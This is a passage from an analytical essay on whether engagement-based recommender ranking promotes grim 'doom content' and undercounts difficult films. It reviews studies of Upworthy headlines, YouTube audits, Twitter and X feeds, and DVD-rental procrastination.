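$$P(\text{picks something})=\frac{\sum_i a_i}{1+\sum_i a_i}, \qquad \text{expected value}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_i a_i\Big)$$

The probability that a viewer engages cannot exceed 1, even though the value she gets has no upper limit. Once she is nearly certain to watch something, showing her a film she would adore barely raises that probability.

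An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A platform has two slots to fill. Popular films have an attraction of 9 for everyone, while niche films have an attraction of 200 for a tenth of viewers and almost none for the rest. If the platform shows two popular films, each viewer picks something 94.7% of the time, and the expected value is 2.9. If it shows a niche fan two niche films, she picks something 99.8% of the time, and the expected value to her is 6.0. The niche films about double her value but raise the platform's measure by only five percentage points.

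To find the niche fans, the platform has to show niche films to people who don't want them. If it gives one of the two slots to a niche film for a single visit, engagement across all viewers drops from 94.7% to 91.0%. Once the platform knows most of the fans and serves them niche films, engagement settles about half a percentage point above where it began. Making up the initial loss then takes around eight more visits, so a platform that judged the experiment on its first day would cancel it before seeing the gain.

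Besbes and colleagues show that maximizing engagement can lead a platform to show everyone popular items indefinitely. Viewers can lose a lot of value this way, and the platform can't detect the loss because a niche film that nobody sees produces no evidence that anybody wanted it. Their proposed policy, PEAR, starts with a mix of popular and niche items, then adapts to each viewer's choices. In their analysis, it gives up little engagement, gains a lot of value, and comes close to the best possible result on both as the platform gives more weight to the future.

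Mixing in a niche item does little harm because viewers who dislike it can pick something else. In the invented example, if the list has ten slots instead of two and one goes to a niche film, a majority viewer's chance of picking something falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Many niche films are silly, and some difficult ones, such as *Schindler's List*, are famous. The model therefore applies only to difficult works that a minority values highly and most people would pass over. It also assumes that people pick what is best for them from the set. Someone who picks crash clips must then like them best, so the model cannot represent doom content. It also cannot represent the man who has had the Holocaust film on his watchlist for weeks and keeps choosing something lighter.

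### An invented example with three titles

Both errors can occur in the same ranking. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a platform shows each of three titles to 1,000 viewers and then asks everyone who started a title whether it was worthwhile.

| | Disaster clips | Comedy | Grim drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who start it | 700 | 500 | 150 |
| Average minutes watched | 20 | 25 | 60 |
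| Starters who call it worthwhile | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| Minutes per viewer shown | 14 | 12.5 | 9 |
| Worthwhile views | 210 | 325 | 127.5 |
| Regretted views | 490 | 175 | 22.5 |
| Worthwhile minus regretted | −280 | 150 | 105 |

Minutes per viewer shown is the number of people who start an item times their average viewing time, divided by the 1,000 people shown it. The clips rank first by this measure. The drama ranks last because 850 people did not start it, although those who did watched three times as long as the clips' viewers and nearly all were pleased with it. Most people started the clips, but most of those who did thought it was a mistake.

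Counting only the views that people called worthwhile does not fully fix the ranking. It puts the comedy on top, which seems right, but the clips still beat the drama by 210 to 127.5. So many people start the clips that the 30% who find them worthwhile outnumber the drama's entire audience. The two would stay in the same order as before even if a platform surveyed everyone and got honest answers.

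Subtracting the regretted views moves the drama ahead of the clips. The drama scores 105 and the clips −280, while the comedy leads with 150. This calculation makes the strong assumption that one regretted view cancels one worthwhile view, but the drama overtakes the clips once a regretted view counts for about 18% as much as a worthwhile one. It overtakes the comedy only if a regretted view counts for about 1.3 times as much as a worthwhile one.

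The drama could also rank above the clips if the measure counted how much people valued each viewing. A yes-or-no answer gives the same credit to a pleasant half hour as to the best film someone has seen all year. If a worthwhile viewing of the drama were worth 1.65 times as much as a worthwhile viewing of the clips, the two would score equally without any subtraction. As in the logit example, the depth of people's satisfaction can keep rising after the count of satisfied people reaches its ceiling.

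Counting the minutes that people found worthwhile also helps. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watched for equally long, the comedy would score 8.1 minutes per person shown it, the drama 7.7 and the clips 4.2. YouTube's "valued watch time" is one such measure. Longer works score higher, however, so a ten-minute film that people admired just as much would gain little.

The table simplifies by counting every view that was not worthwhile as regretted. Many people who say something was not worth their time are merely indifferent, so a real survey would need a middle answer.

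### Can personalization rescue the drama?

A modern platform can show different lists to different people within the 1,000. Suppose 80 of the drama's 150 starters belong to a group of 100 viewers the platform can identify, perhaps because they have watched similar films. Within that group, the drama averages 80 × 60 / 100 = 48 minutes per person shown it. The clips last only 20 minutes on average, so they could not match this even if all 100 people started them. Ranking by watch time alone then puts the drama first for the people most likely to want it, without a survey.

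There is evidence that better personalization moves viewing away from the biggest hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 60-day experiment on about 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, run from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improvements raised total viewing and shifted recommendations and plays from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones. Personalization may also leave people better off in money terms. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalized rankings brought substantial but unevenly distributed gains over a bestseller list.

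The Netflix result is less encouraging for obscure works, because the improvements had minimal effects on the most niche titles. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests popular titles when it has too little data to tell who would like a less popular one. A better algorithm needs less data, and moderately popular titles benefit most because they have enough viewers for the improvement to matter. A grim drama with a decent following might therefore benefit, but a very obscure one probably would not. The experiment counted plays, so we can't tell from it whether people were glad they had watched, or whether any of the titles that gained were dark. All of the researchers worked at Netflix.

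To find the group of 100, the platform needs evidence that its members like this sort of drama. That evidence comes from films that they or people with similar histories have started, so somebody first had to come across one. In the invented example, showing the drama in place of the clips to 1,000 people reduces viewing by an average of 5 minutes per person, or 5,000 minutes altogether. If the 100 would otherwise have watched the clips for the average 14 minutes, each later drama of the same appeal gains 34 minutes per person in the group, or 3,400 minutes. The total gain exceeds the trial's loss by the second such drama, but a platform that ranks only by existing evidence will never run the trial.

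The shortage of data can also get worse with time. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model a recommender that learns from its users while the users decide how much to engage. When a majority produces most of the data, the system can increasingly favour that majority while its recommendations for niche users decline in quality. They also find conditions under which the platform keeps both groups, so this outcome isn't inevitable. They tested the theory on synthetic data and on logs from a commercial music service.

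Even if the recommender identifies the group perfectly, 70 of the 150 people who start the drama are outside it. The drama averages only 4.7 minutes per person among the other 900 viewers, so the clips still rank above it for them. As a result, about 60 people who would have found the drama worthwhile do not get it as their first suggestion.

More seriously, personalization does not correct the clips' score. Suppose the platform offers the drama to the group of 100 and the clips to everyone else. If the 900 respond to the clips as before, 630 start them and 441 regret it, compared with 490 when everyone saw the clips. Better predictions could increase the damage, because a more accurate model of watch time is better at finding the people who cannot stop. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional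 reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn what people react to, not what they would choose on reflection.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model of Kleinberg and colleagues to examine whether a viewer can correct the algorithm herself by turning the clips down. Her reflective system decides whether to start an item, her impulsive system decides how long to stay, and the algorithm learns what kind of user she is from what she starts. Suppose the clips hold her for 40 minutes whenever she starts them, while short documentaries, which she values more, hold her for 10. Even if she accepts every documentary, she would have to refuse more than three quarters of the clips for the documentaries to yield more viewing time.

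By refusing the clips, she gives up whatever they would have offered her that evening in return for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the rest end up with what suits the algorithm's objective. How far ahead they need to look depends partly on the feedback the platform lets them give. In the model, they need to look considerably less far ahead if they can make an extra click on a button that only registers strong disinterest.

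## Does optimizing for engagement promote doom content that people do not value?

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how a feed could fill up with clips that a viewer neither wants nor manages to stop watching, but it says nothing about whether those clips would be grim. People who think they would be usually have three claims in mind:

- People pick negative material more readily than other material.
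- Ranking systems add to this, making feeds darker than people's own choices would.
- People do not value the result.

Each claim can be true without the others. Readers might click on grim headlines and be glad they did, or a feed might be full of disasters only because the user follows accounts that post them. To show that engagement ranking promotes doom content that people do not value, researchers would need evidence that the second and third claims hold for the same items, but most studies address only one claim.

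### Do people pick negative material?

The best-known evidence comes from Upworthy, a website that grew very fast in the early 2010s by testing its headlines. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site showed some of them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines that people saw more than 205 million times. It used a standard dictionary of positive and negative words to count how many of each the headlines contained. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful".

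In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of only 1.39%, so one more negative word would mean about 142 clicks per 10,000 views instead of 139. Other differences in wording can change the click rate much more. Four headlines for a story about a little girl and five cartoons had click rates ranging from 0.66% to 1.10%. The most successful ended with "It Still Crushed Me", while the least successful included the phrase "Incredibly Troubling".

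The effect is small, but there is good evidence that wording caused it, because the competing headlines all belonged to the same story. Sad and frightening headlines would both count as dark content here, but at Upworthy words associated with sadness raised clicks and words associated with fear lowered them, by about 0.7% in each case for a typical difference in how many such words a headline contained. Words associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected all three kinds to attract readers.

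Upworthy may also be unusual. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, finds no average effect of negative language in more than 150,000 randomized headline tests from 398 news platforms. The effect differed greatly between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why. Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggest that the effect depends on what readers want. Negative language put off people who wanted credible information, because it made them suspect manipulation, but it could make content more appealing to people who wanted enjoyment. This might explain the result at Upworthy, which specialized in viral stories, although its archive doesn't record what individual visitors wanted.

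The larger collection of tests considerably weakens the general claim that people click on bad news. Some audiences do, but a recommender trained on data from all 398 platforms would be unlikely to learn to favour negative wording everywhere.

The evidence on sharing points to a bigger effect. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) combines data on 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites with about 579 million posts on Facebook and Twitter. Users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles, though this varied by site and platform. Unlike the Upworthy headlines, these articles covered different stories, so people may have shared the negative ones because they reported more important events, such as wars. Robertson and colleagues also point out that people share publicly, partly to manage their reputation, but click in private.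 A feed that optimizes for predicted shares will therefore learn something different from one that optimizes for predicted clicks.

People also differ in their appetite for bad news. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, studied about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews over six months. Their data covered every story in a user's feed and which ones the user opened, so they could separate what the app offered from what people chose. They found lasting differences in how strongly users favoured negative stories. If these differences are mostly stable traits, they argue, an app may cater to a reader's existing bias without changing it, but if the bias depends more on the moment, what the app shows can change it more.

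### From a reader's habits to her feed

Noh and Soroka found that these individual differences also appeared in the personalized feeds, which reflected users' earlier selections. Copying past selections can make someone's reading darker even if the app doesn't favour bad news and the reader's taste never changes. Suppose a reader is twice as likely to open a negative story as a positive one, and the app starts her with an even mix. Two thirds of the stories she opens will be negative. If the app then changes its mix to match what she opened, four fifths of her reading will be negative, and after another round, eight ninths. Real recommenders use other signals and add variety, so they may stop well short of this.

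To find out how much a real ranking system adds, Habib and Nithyanand used software to run several hundred YouTube accounts. Each started from a video about news, fitness or gaming, or from one picked at random from the whole site. The software fetched 20 "Up Next" recommendations, scored each transcript for a quality such as negative sentiment, added the highest-scoring video to the account's watch history, and repeated this for 100 videos. Control accounts started from the same videos but chose at random. The researchers compared the average scores of all the recommendations the two groups received.

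They also ran accounts that chose videos by how often the letter "h" appeared in the transcript. Because this choice involves no emotional preference, these accounts show how large a rise the procedure can produce without one. The table gives the increase over the control accounts. The brackets give the same differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores ordinarily vary, to make the columns easier to compare.

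| Starting video | Chose negative tone | Chose positive tone | Chose the letter "h" |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 77% (1.03) | 49% (0.50) | 32% (0.34) |
| Fitness | 46% (0.70) | 41% (0.50) | 27% (0.29) |
| Gaming | 55% (0.83) | 4% (0.06) | 25% (0.26) |
| Random | 24% (0.30) | 46% (0.53) | 20% (0.48) |

In the three topic categories, YouTube's recommendations followed negative choices more than positive ones, with the widest gap in gaming. From random starting videos, they followed positive choices more, and the rise for negative tone was not statistically significant. Measured in standard deviations, the letter-frequency accounts showed a larger rise there than the accounts that chose negative videos. The paper's title mentions only negative emotions, and its text describes the response to positive sentiment in news and fitness as limited or absent, but its figures for that response, 49% and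 41%, are both statistically significant.

Anger had the largest percentage increases, ranging from 90% with random starting videos to 271% in fitness. A percentage increase can be large because the control accounts' score was low. In news, anger rose by 0.73 standard deviations, less than negative tone did.

YouTube's recommendations contained more negative videos, but their order hardly depended on tone. For the accounts that chose negative videos, the correlation between a video's tone score and its rank was between 0.01 and 0.07. Even at 0.07, tone accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in rank.

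Habib and Nithyanand expected watch history to strengthen the effect, so they also requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in. These recommendations mostly matched the account's chosen emotion more closely. For anger, they scored roughly 6% to 9% higher in all four categories. News was a partial exception, because watch history strengthened negative sentiment there by about 4% and grievance by 12%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the video being watched, because YouTube suggests videos that resemble it or that other viewers watched next. The researchers suggest that personalization may dilute this effect by adding variety.

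They also isolated the effect of viewing history by periodically requesting recommendations for a fixed set of videos that the accounts had not chosen. Accounts with a history of negative videos received recommendations that were more negative than the controls' by 6% for news videos, 12% for gaming and 6% for random ones. Accounts with a history of positive videos received recommendations that were 13% more positive for random videos and 6% more positive for news, with no clear change for gaming. This is evidence that YouTube's recommendations for unrelated videos reflect the emotional tone of what a viewer has watched before, though the effect is modest and occurs with positive videos as well as negative ones.

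The accounts that chose negative videos also did not clearly spiral downwards. Compared with the controls, recommendations increasingly matched the chosen quality for anger, grievance, group identity and positive sentiment. The increase was largest for positive sentiment, and it was smaller and not statistically significant for general negative sentiment.

This audit has several weaknesses. The software scored only transcripts, so it could not detect frightening images or mournful music. It also could not separate an emotion from the subjects and channels that go with it. The preprint is unfinished, with placeholders for some numbers and inconsistent counts of the starting videos. Most importantly, almost nobody chooses the bleakest of 20 videos a hundred times in a row. The accounts show how YouTube responds to such a viewer, but not how many there are. Habib and Nithyanand cite earlier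 studies of radical videos in which real users chose more radical material than YouTube recommended to them.

### Twitter's ranking and people's own ratings

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing both what an algorithm promotes and whether people value it, because it asked Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets from both lists in random order, reporting how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, how the tweet made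 them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

Comparing the ranked tweets with recent ones from followed accounts shows what the algorithm adds, since a gloomy feed might otherwise only reflect whom people follow. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), sadness (0.22) and anxiety (0.23) than the recent ones. Readers also felt angrier (0.27), sadder (0.09) and more anxious (0.12).

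If we drew one tweet at random from each list, and the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, the algorithm's tweet would express more anger about 63% of the time and make the reader sadder about 53% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the lists were alike. The algorithm increased the sadness expressed in the tweets more than twice as much as it increased readers' sadness, so scoring only the text would overstate the effect on readers' feelings.

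The algorithm's tweets made readers feel more happiness (0.12), sadness, anger and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less of the other three, because Twitter wants people to come back. The algorithm seems to have picked tweets that provoked strong emotions, anger well above the rest, rather than simply gloomy tweets. Anger dominated even more among political tweets, where tweet authors expressed 0.75 more of it and readers felt 0.37 more.

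Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. Experiments at Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so the algorithm increased time spent without showing users much more of what they said they wanted. For political tweets, participants preferred the recent ones to the algorithm's by 0.18 standard deviations. This is the clearest evidence here that engagement ranking promotes material people do not value, but the emotion it amplified most in political tweets was anger, so it is much weaker evidence about sad or frightening posts.

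The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted more like them, scoring each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with the algorithm's selection, these ten expressed and caused less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile towards political opponents.

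The new list was less partisan because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between those who read the new list and those who read the algorithm's. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

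This simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. A platform choosing from thousands might find polite tweets from the other side that readers would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row may have tired them. Over the years, the algorithm may have made the recent tweets in the comparison feed angrier too, because it influences whom people follow and rewards authors who write what it promotes.

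Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that moved very hostile political posts lower in people's Twitter feeds. People kept liking and sharing posts as much as before. This early result suggests that some of the unwanted material brings platforms little engagement.

### Likes, replies and personal values

People can also say what matters to them in general instead of judging one tweet at a time. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values in September and October 2024, using a standard psychological list of 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed. The researchers then examined which values made a post more likely to reach the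 ranked "For You" feed.

For each person, the study compared how she ranked values by importance with how strongly the algorithm promoted them. The average correlation was −0.150, which means the algorithm tended slightly to promote the values users considered less important. The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. By contrast, the correlation between people's own values and those in all the posts from accounts they followed was 0.302. People had chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, but the algorithm then promoted the posts that matched less well. A replication found a similar result for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive correlation for Republicans (0.037), so the mismatch is not universal.

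Replies might explain it. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on party and action. For replies, the correlation was slightly negative for Democrats (−0.070) and slightly positive for Republicans (0.056). Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's published formula gave them by far the heaviest weight of the three. Someone who argues with a post she hates may therefore see more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs causal testing, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

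Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the study, goes further, saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite. If the explanation is right, the problem is counting an angry reply as a strong sign of approval.

An earlier experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let people configure a feed by the values they wanted to see more of. The resulting feeds contained more posts about other people's welfare, and their order was uncorrelated with that of people's existing engagement feeds. This is a weaker result than a negative correlation, but it also suggests that engagement is a poor guide to what people ask for.

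Neither study measured how dark the posts were. A post about a flood might express concern for security if it dwells on the danger, or caring if it dwells on the victims. X's algorithm promoted posts that expressed concern for security and demoted posts that expressed caring, so it may have favoured more alarming descriptions of the same flood. This is speculation, since Epstein and colleagues did not compare posts about the same events.

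### Measuring doomscrolling

Doomscrolling is the habit of reading one piece of bad news after another even though it makes you feel worse. In PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*, Claire Robertson, the Upworthy study's first author, describes doing this during the Covid pandemic: "I knew it made me feel bad, but I kept going back". This experience led her to study headlines.

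She describes going back to the news and how she felt, but does not say whether the reading was worthwhile. Some of what she read may have helped her decide whether to visit her parents. A measure of doomscrolling that counted only minutes of negative news would treat this reading the same as the fifth article repeating the same death toll. Adding a question about mood would not fully separate the two, because both could make her feel bad.

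A better measure would record three things: how grim the material was, whether the reader continued after she wanted to stop, and whether she later thought it had been worth her time. An app could measure the second by occasionally asking her mid-session whether she wants to continue, and the third by asking her the next day about one or two specific articles. The questions would have to be rare, because frequent interruptions would probably make her scroll less and so change the behavior being measured.

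Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, ran four studies with 1,145 participants. They used software to score how positive or negative the text was on web pages participants chose to visit, and connected the scores with how participants felt. They report that the tone of what people read affects their mental health, which in turn influences the tone of what they look for next.

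What people browse may reflect a passing mood rather than their taste. Suppose someone has a bad week and reads a lot of gloomy pages. A recommender may treat this as a lasting preference and offer her more, which could prolong her low mood. This can happen even if nobody designed the software to exploit sadness. Noh and Soroka's question of how much of the bias is temporary therefore matters in practice.

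But reading a lot of negative text isn't necessarily a mistake. A page about the symptoms of depression could score as very negative and still persuade someone to see a doctor. People also turn to sad music when they are distressed, and some find it consoling. Harm to mood should count, but it is only part of how readers judge what they read.

### Can unpleasant news be worth reading?

The most serious objection to the case against engagement ranking is that bad news is often important. According to a common evolutionary explanation described by Robertson and colleagues, people pay attention to negative information because it helps them plan for dangers and avoid them. A feed that left out a nearby wildfire to keep its readers calm would fail them. On this view, readers click on grim stories because they sensibly want to stay informed, even though the stories make them sad.

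The Twitter study gives this some support. Participants felt sadder, angrier and more anxious with the algorithm's tweets, yet overall they wanted those tweets slightly more. The algorithm also raised happiness, so we can't tell from the averages whether they wanted the sad tweets or the cheerful ones.

The objection is weaker for the Upworthy headlines. Visitors saw different headlines for the same story, so the story's importance cannot explain the extra clicks on the negative versions. At most, a negative word could have told some readers more accurately what the story was about. The effect was small, but it shows that negative wording can attract more clicks even when the story is the same.

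How much bad news a person has already read also matters, as with the fourth hour of earthquake coverage. Noh and Soroka cite research linking negative information to greater attention and interest, and other research linking it to news avoidance and falling political engagement. Both could be true of the same reader, who might pay close attention for a few weeks and then delete the app.

Asking people what they want does not fully answer the objection either. In the Twitter simulation, choosing tweets by people's stated preferences removed tweets from their political opponents, some of which may have been worth reading. The survey also asked whether people wanted tweets like the one they were shown "when they used Twitter". Someone who values war reporting but reads it in a newspaper might want jokes on Twitter instead, and her answer would count against the war reporting.

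Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* quotes the researcher Brian Knutson, who calls the spread of negative news through feeds "affective pollution" that makes social strife worse. He suggests that users could filter out strongly negative and misleading posts with the kind of software researchers use to measure sentiment. Filtering out misleading posts makes sense, but a filter on tone would remove a careful report on a famine along with a post that uses the famine to provoke a quarrel.

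Very little of this research separates doom content from dark material that people value. The headline tests measure only clicks, and the YouTube tests use automated accounts, which can't show whether people value the videos. Kelly and Sharot connect reading with mood, while Epstein and colleagues compare posts with people's general values. Only Milli and colleagues asked people about individual items, but the items were all tweets and they asked immediately. None of these studies tested films or other art, or the kind of disaster clips that kept the woman on the video app awake.

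Researchers could study this question further with the published Twitter data, which include readers' ratings of how sad each tweet made them and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They could separate the sad tweets that people wanted from the ones they did not, then check how often each kind appeared among the algorithm's ten tweets and among the ten most recent. If the algorithm mostly added unwanted sad tweets, that would be direct evidence that it promoted doom content. If it added both kinds equally, it would be making people sadder without favouring the ones people did not want. The same comparison for anxiety would show whether frightening tweets follow the pattern of the angry political ones.

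## Do viewing records and ratings undercount difficult works?

Participants in the Twitter study rated tweets that researchers showed them. Film viewers, however, must choose a film and spend two or three hours watching it before they have an opinion to report. A grim film can lose potential viewers when they choose what to watch, even if many of them would have been glad to see it.

Two studies from before the streaming era measured how people's choice of film changes when they choose for later instead of for now.

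### Films for tonight and films for next week

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) gave people a real choice between "highbrow" and "lowbrow" films. They called the highbrow films virtues, which have a small drawback now and a larger benefit later, and the lowbrow films vices, which have the reverse. Some participants chose all their films at once, so they would not see most of them until later. Others chose one at a time. As the researchers predicted, people who chose everything at once picked more highbrow films and a more varied mix. A second experiment, with lottery tickets, also supported both predictions.

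The economist David Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, reports how people chose from a list of 24 films that included lowbrow ones, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and highbrow ones, such as *Schindler's List*. When people picked a film for the same night, 34% chose a highbrow one. That share rose to 63% for the following Wednesday and 71% for the Wednesday after that.

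According to The Washington Times' *Spinach films* (2010), most participants included *Schindler's List* among their three films, but most did not choose it for the first day. The details may be unreliable, because this is a popular retelling and it puts the viewings two days apart, while Laibson puts them a week apart.

Laibson explains the reversal with a model in which people give full weight to what they get now and multiply everything later by a fraction, β. Suppose the light film has an immediate benefit *f*, while the serious one has a smaller immediate benefit *s* and a delayed benefit *d*, such as having something to think about for weeks. Tonight, the viewer picks the light film if *f* is greater than *s* + β*d*. When he chooses for next week, both films lie in the future, so β applies to all the benefits and cancels out. He then picks the serious film if *s* + *d* is greater than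 *f*. He will change his mind between the two occasions whenever

$$s+\beta d \;<\; f \;<\; s+d$$

Laibson sets *f* at 7, *s* and *d* at 4 each, and β at one half. For tonight, the comedy scores 7 against 6 for *Schindler's List*, but for next week *Schindler's List* scores 4 against 3.5 for the comedy. With these values, the viewer would pick the comedy every evening while sincerely planning to watch *Schindler's List* the next week.

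A streaming service mostly observes choices about what to watch now, because subscribers usually start a title as soon as they choose it. They choose what to watch later mainly by adding titles to a watchlist.

The model doesn't explain why the share of lowbrow choices fell further between the first Wednesday and the second, because β reduces every benefit equally on both dates. Discounting each extra week at a steady rate wouldn't explain it either, since that would shrink the benefits of both films in the same proportion. A discount rate that keeps declining with delay could explain it, as in the hyperbolic discounting that Read and colleagues assumed. The difference may also come from chance or from the taste for variety that they predicted. Someone who has picked a comedy for tonight may want something different later, whatever he thinks of its long-term rewards.

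### Four months of DVD rentals

By 2006, subscribers to Netflix's postal DVD service had also noticed that they put off difficult films and watched lighter ones. Decision Science News' *Catchy Name Given to Netflix Guilt* credits a Newsweek blogger with naming the habit. His example was watching *The 40-Year-Old Virgin* but not *City of God*. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, tested the idea on the records of Quickflix, an Australian company with a similar service. Customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep three discs at a time for as long as they liked. They ranked the films they wanted in a queue, and Quickflix posted the next one when they returned a disc. The data cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006.

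To learn which films people felt they should watch and which they simply wanted to watch, the researchers paid 145 Americans to rate 60 films each. Participants rated each film from 1 to 7 twice, once as a "should" film with long-term value and once as a "want" film with short-term value. Each film's score was its "should" rating minus its "want" rating. Five hundred of the rated films were also in the Quickflix catalogue. The researchers used these to work out how the score depended on features such as genre, age and classification, then estimated scores for all 17,258 Quickflix titles. The features explained 44% of the variation among the 500 films, so many individual estimates must be quite inaccurate. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning 1942 documentary about fighting in New Guinea, ranked highest, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, ranked lowest.

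Customers kept "should" films slightly longer. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with keeping a disc 2% longer, or about six hours on the average rental of 12 days. The gap was wider between films at the extremes, and the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers who returned the second film before the first had presumably watched them in the reverse of the order they had planned. This happened in 13.3% of pairs when the first film had the higher "should" score and in 11.3% when it had the lower one. The true difference is probably larger, because some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived and so could not have reversed the order. However, when the researchers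 analysed customers individually, only about 55% showed the expected pattern in how long they kept discs.

Quickflix's rental records also leave out films that customers kept moving down their lists and never received. A reader of *More on Netflix* (Farrell, 2004), a blog post about neglected rentals, commented that depressing "must-watch" films sink to the bottom of the queue and may never ship.

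### Are "should" films dark films?

The study's scores don't measure how painful a film is, though it is often cited for the claim that people put off painful films. The table shows how a film's genre changed its "should" score and how long customers kept it, with other features held constant. An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Genre | Change in "should" score | Change in time kept |
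|---|---|---|
| Documentary | +1.95* | +1.1% |
| Drama | +0.48* | +1.6%* |
| Foreign | +0.34 | +5.3%* |
| Thriller | −0.59* | +0.4% |
| Crime | −0.73* | −0.2% |
| Comedy | −0.83* | −1.5%* |
| Horror | −1.01* | −1.0% |

The volunteers thought of horror films as even less of a duty than comedies. Customers kept horror, crime and thriller discs about as long as expected from the films' other features, so there is no sign here that frightening or violent subjects put people off once they had rented the film. They kept foreign films longest, perhaps because tired viewers do not want to read subtitles. Another commenter on Farrell's post had often avoided the effort of watching black-and-white classics at the end of a long day by choosing "bloody shlock" instead, and regretted it.

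Dramas stayed slightly longer than average and comedies slightly less, which would fit a reluctance to watch sad films, but many dramas aren't tragedies. *Schindler's List* is highbrow, harrowing and over three hours long, so when someone puts it off, we can't tell which of these is the reason.

### Does putting a film off mean wanting it?

Perhaps the people who queued *Kokoda Frontline* liked the idea of having seen it but did not much want to watch it. Their delay would then accurately reflect their low interest, which the queue would overstate.

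Milkman and colleagues believe that customers were mostly procrastinating. They surveyed 121 people who had rented a "should" film before a "want" film but returned the "want" film first. Of these, 64.5% said the "want" film had been more appealing when the time came, 31.4% said they had been saving the "should" film until they were in the mood for it, and only 4.1% said they had kept the "should" film longer because they liked it so much more. The extra delay also shrank with practice. An increase of one standard deviation in the score added about 2.1% to the time kept for a customer with a typical number of past rentals, but about 1.3% for a customer with one standard deviation more rentals. Experienced customers did not rent fewer "should" films, so they seem to have learned to watch them sooner. Milkman and colleagues argue that people would have had nothing to learn if the delay had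 been a sensible way of waiting for the right mood.

That argument isn't conclusive, because people can also get better at waiting for the right mood. They might, for example, arrange for a demanding film to arrive when they expect to have time for it. One of Farrell's commenters did something like this by managing her queue so that she never had more than one "virtue" film at home. The survey answer that most people chose is ambiguous too, since people who found another film more appealing at the time may never have much wanted to see the first.

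Farrell's post also quotes a correspondent, Hunt Stilwell, who doubts whether it makes sense to call films virtues or vices at all. Smoking does delayed harm, but a silly film takes little from the viewer besides time, so on this view a person who watches *Armageddon* after work hasn't given in to a vice.

Read and colleagues ended by asking whether choices made in advance or choices made at the time are closer to what people "really" want. In *Now or Later?*, a lecture on procrastination, Crawford (2014) reports that most behavioural economists would favour the choice made in advance, which also tends to match people's later judgements of their own decisions. Others think it wrong to overrule the person choosing now, and Crawford adds that economists were the ones who defined "bias".

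Whether a film is difficult art depends on the viewer's judgement after watching it, so neither choice settles the question. Rental dates don't record that judgement, but a service could collect it fairly easily by asking people about films they had watched after months on their watchlists, and comparing the answers with those for films they had started on impulse. If people thought more highly of the postponed films, the delay would have concealed real value. Otherwise, people probably added many of them for show.

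### Starts, completions and early exits

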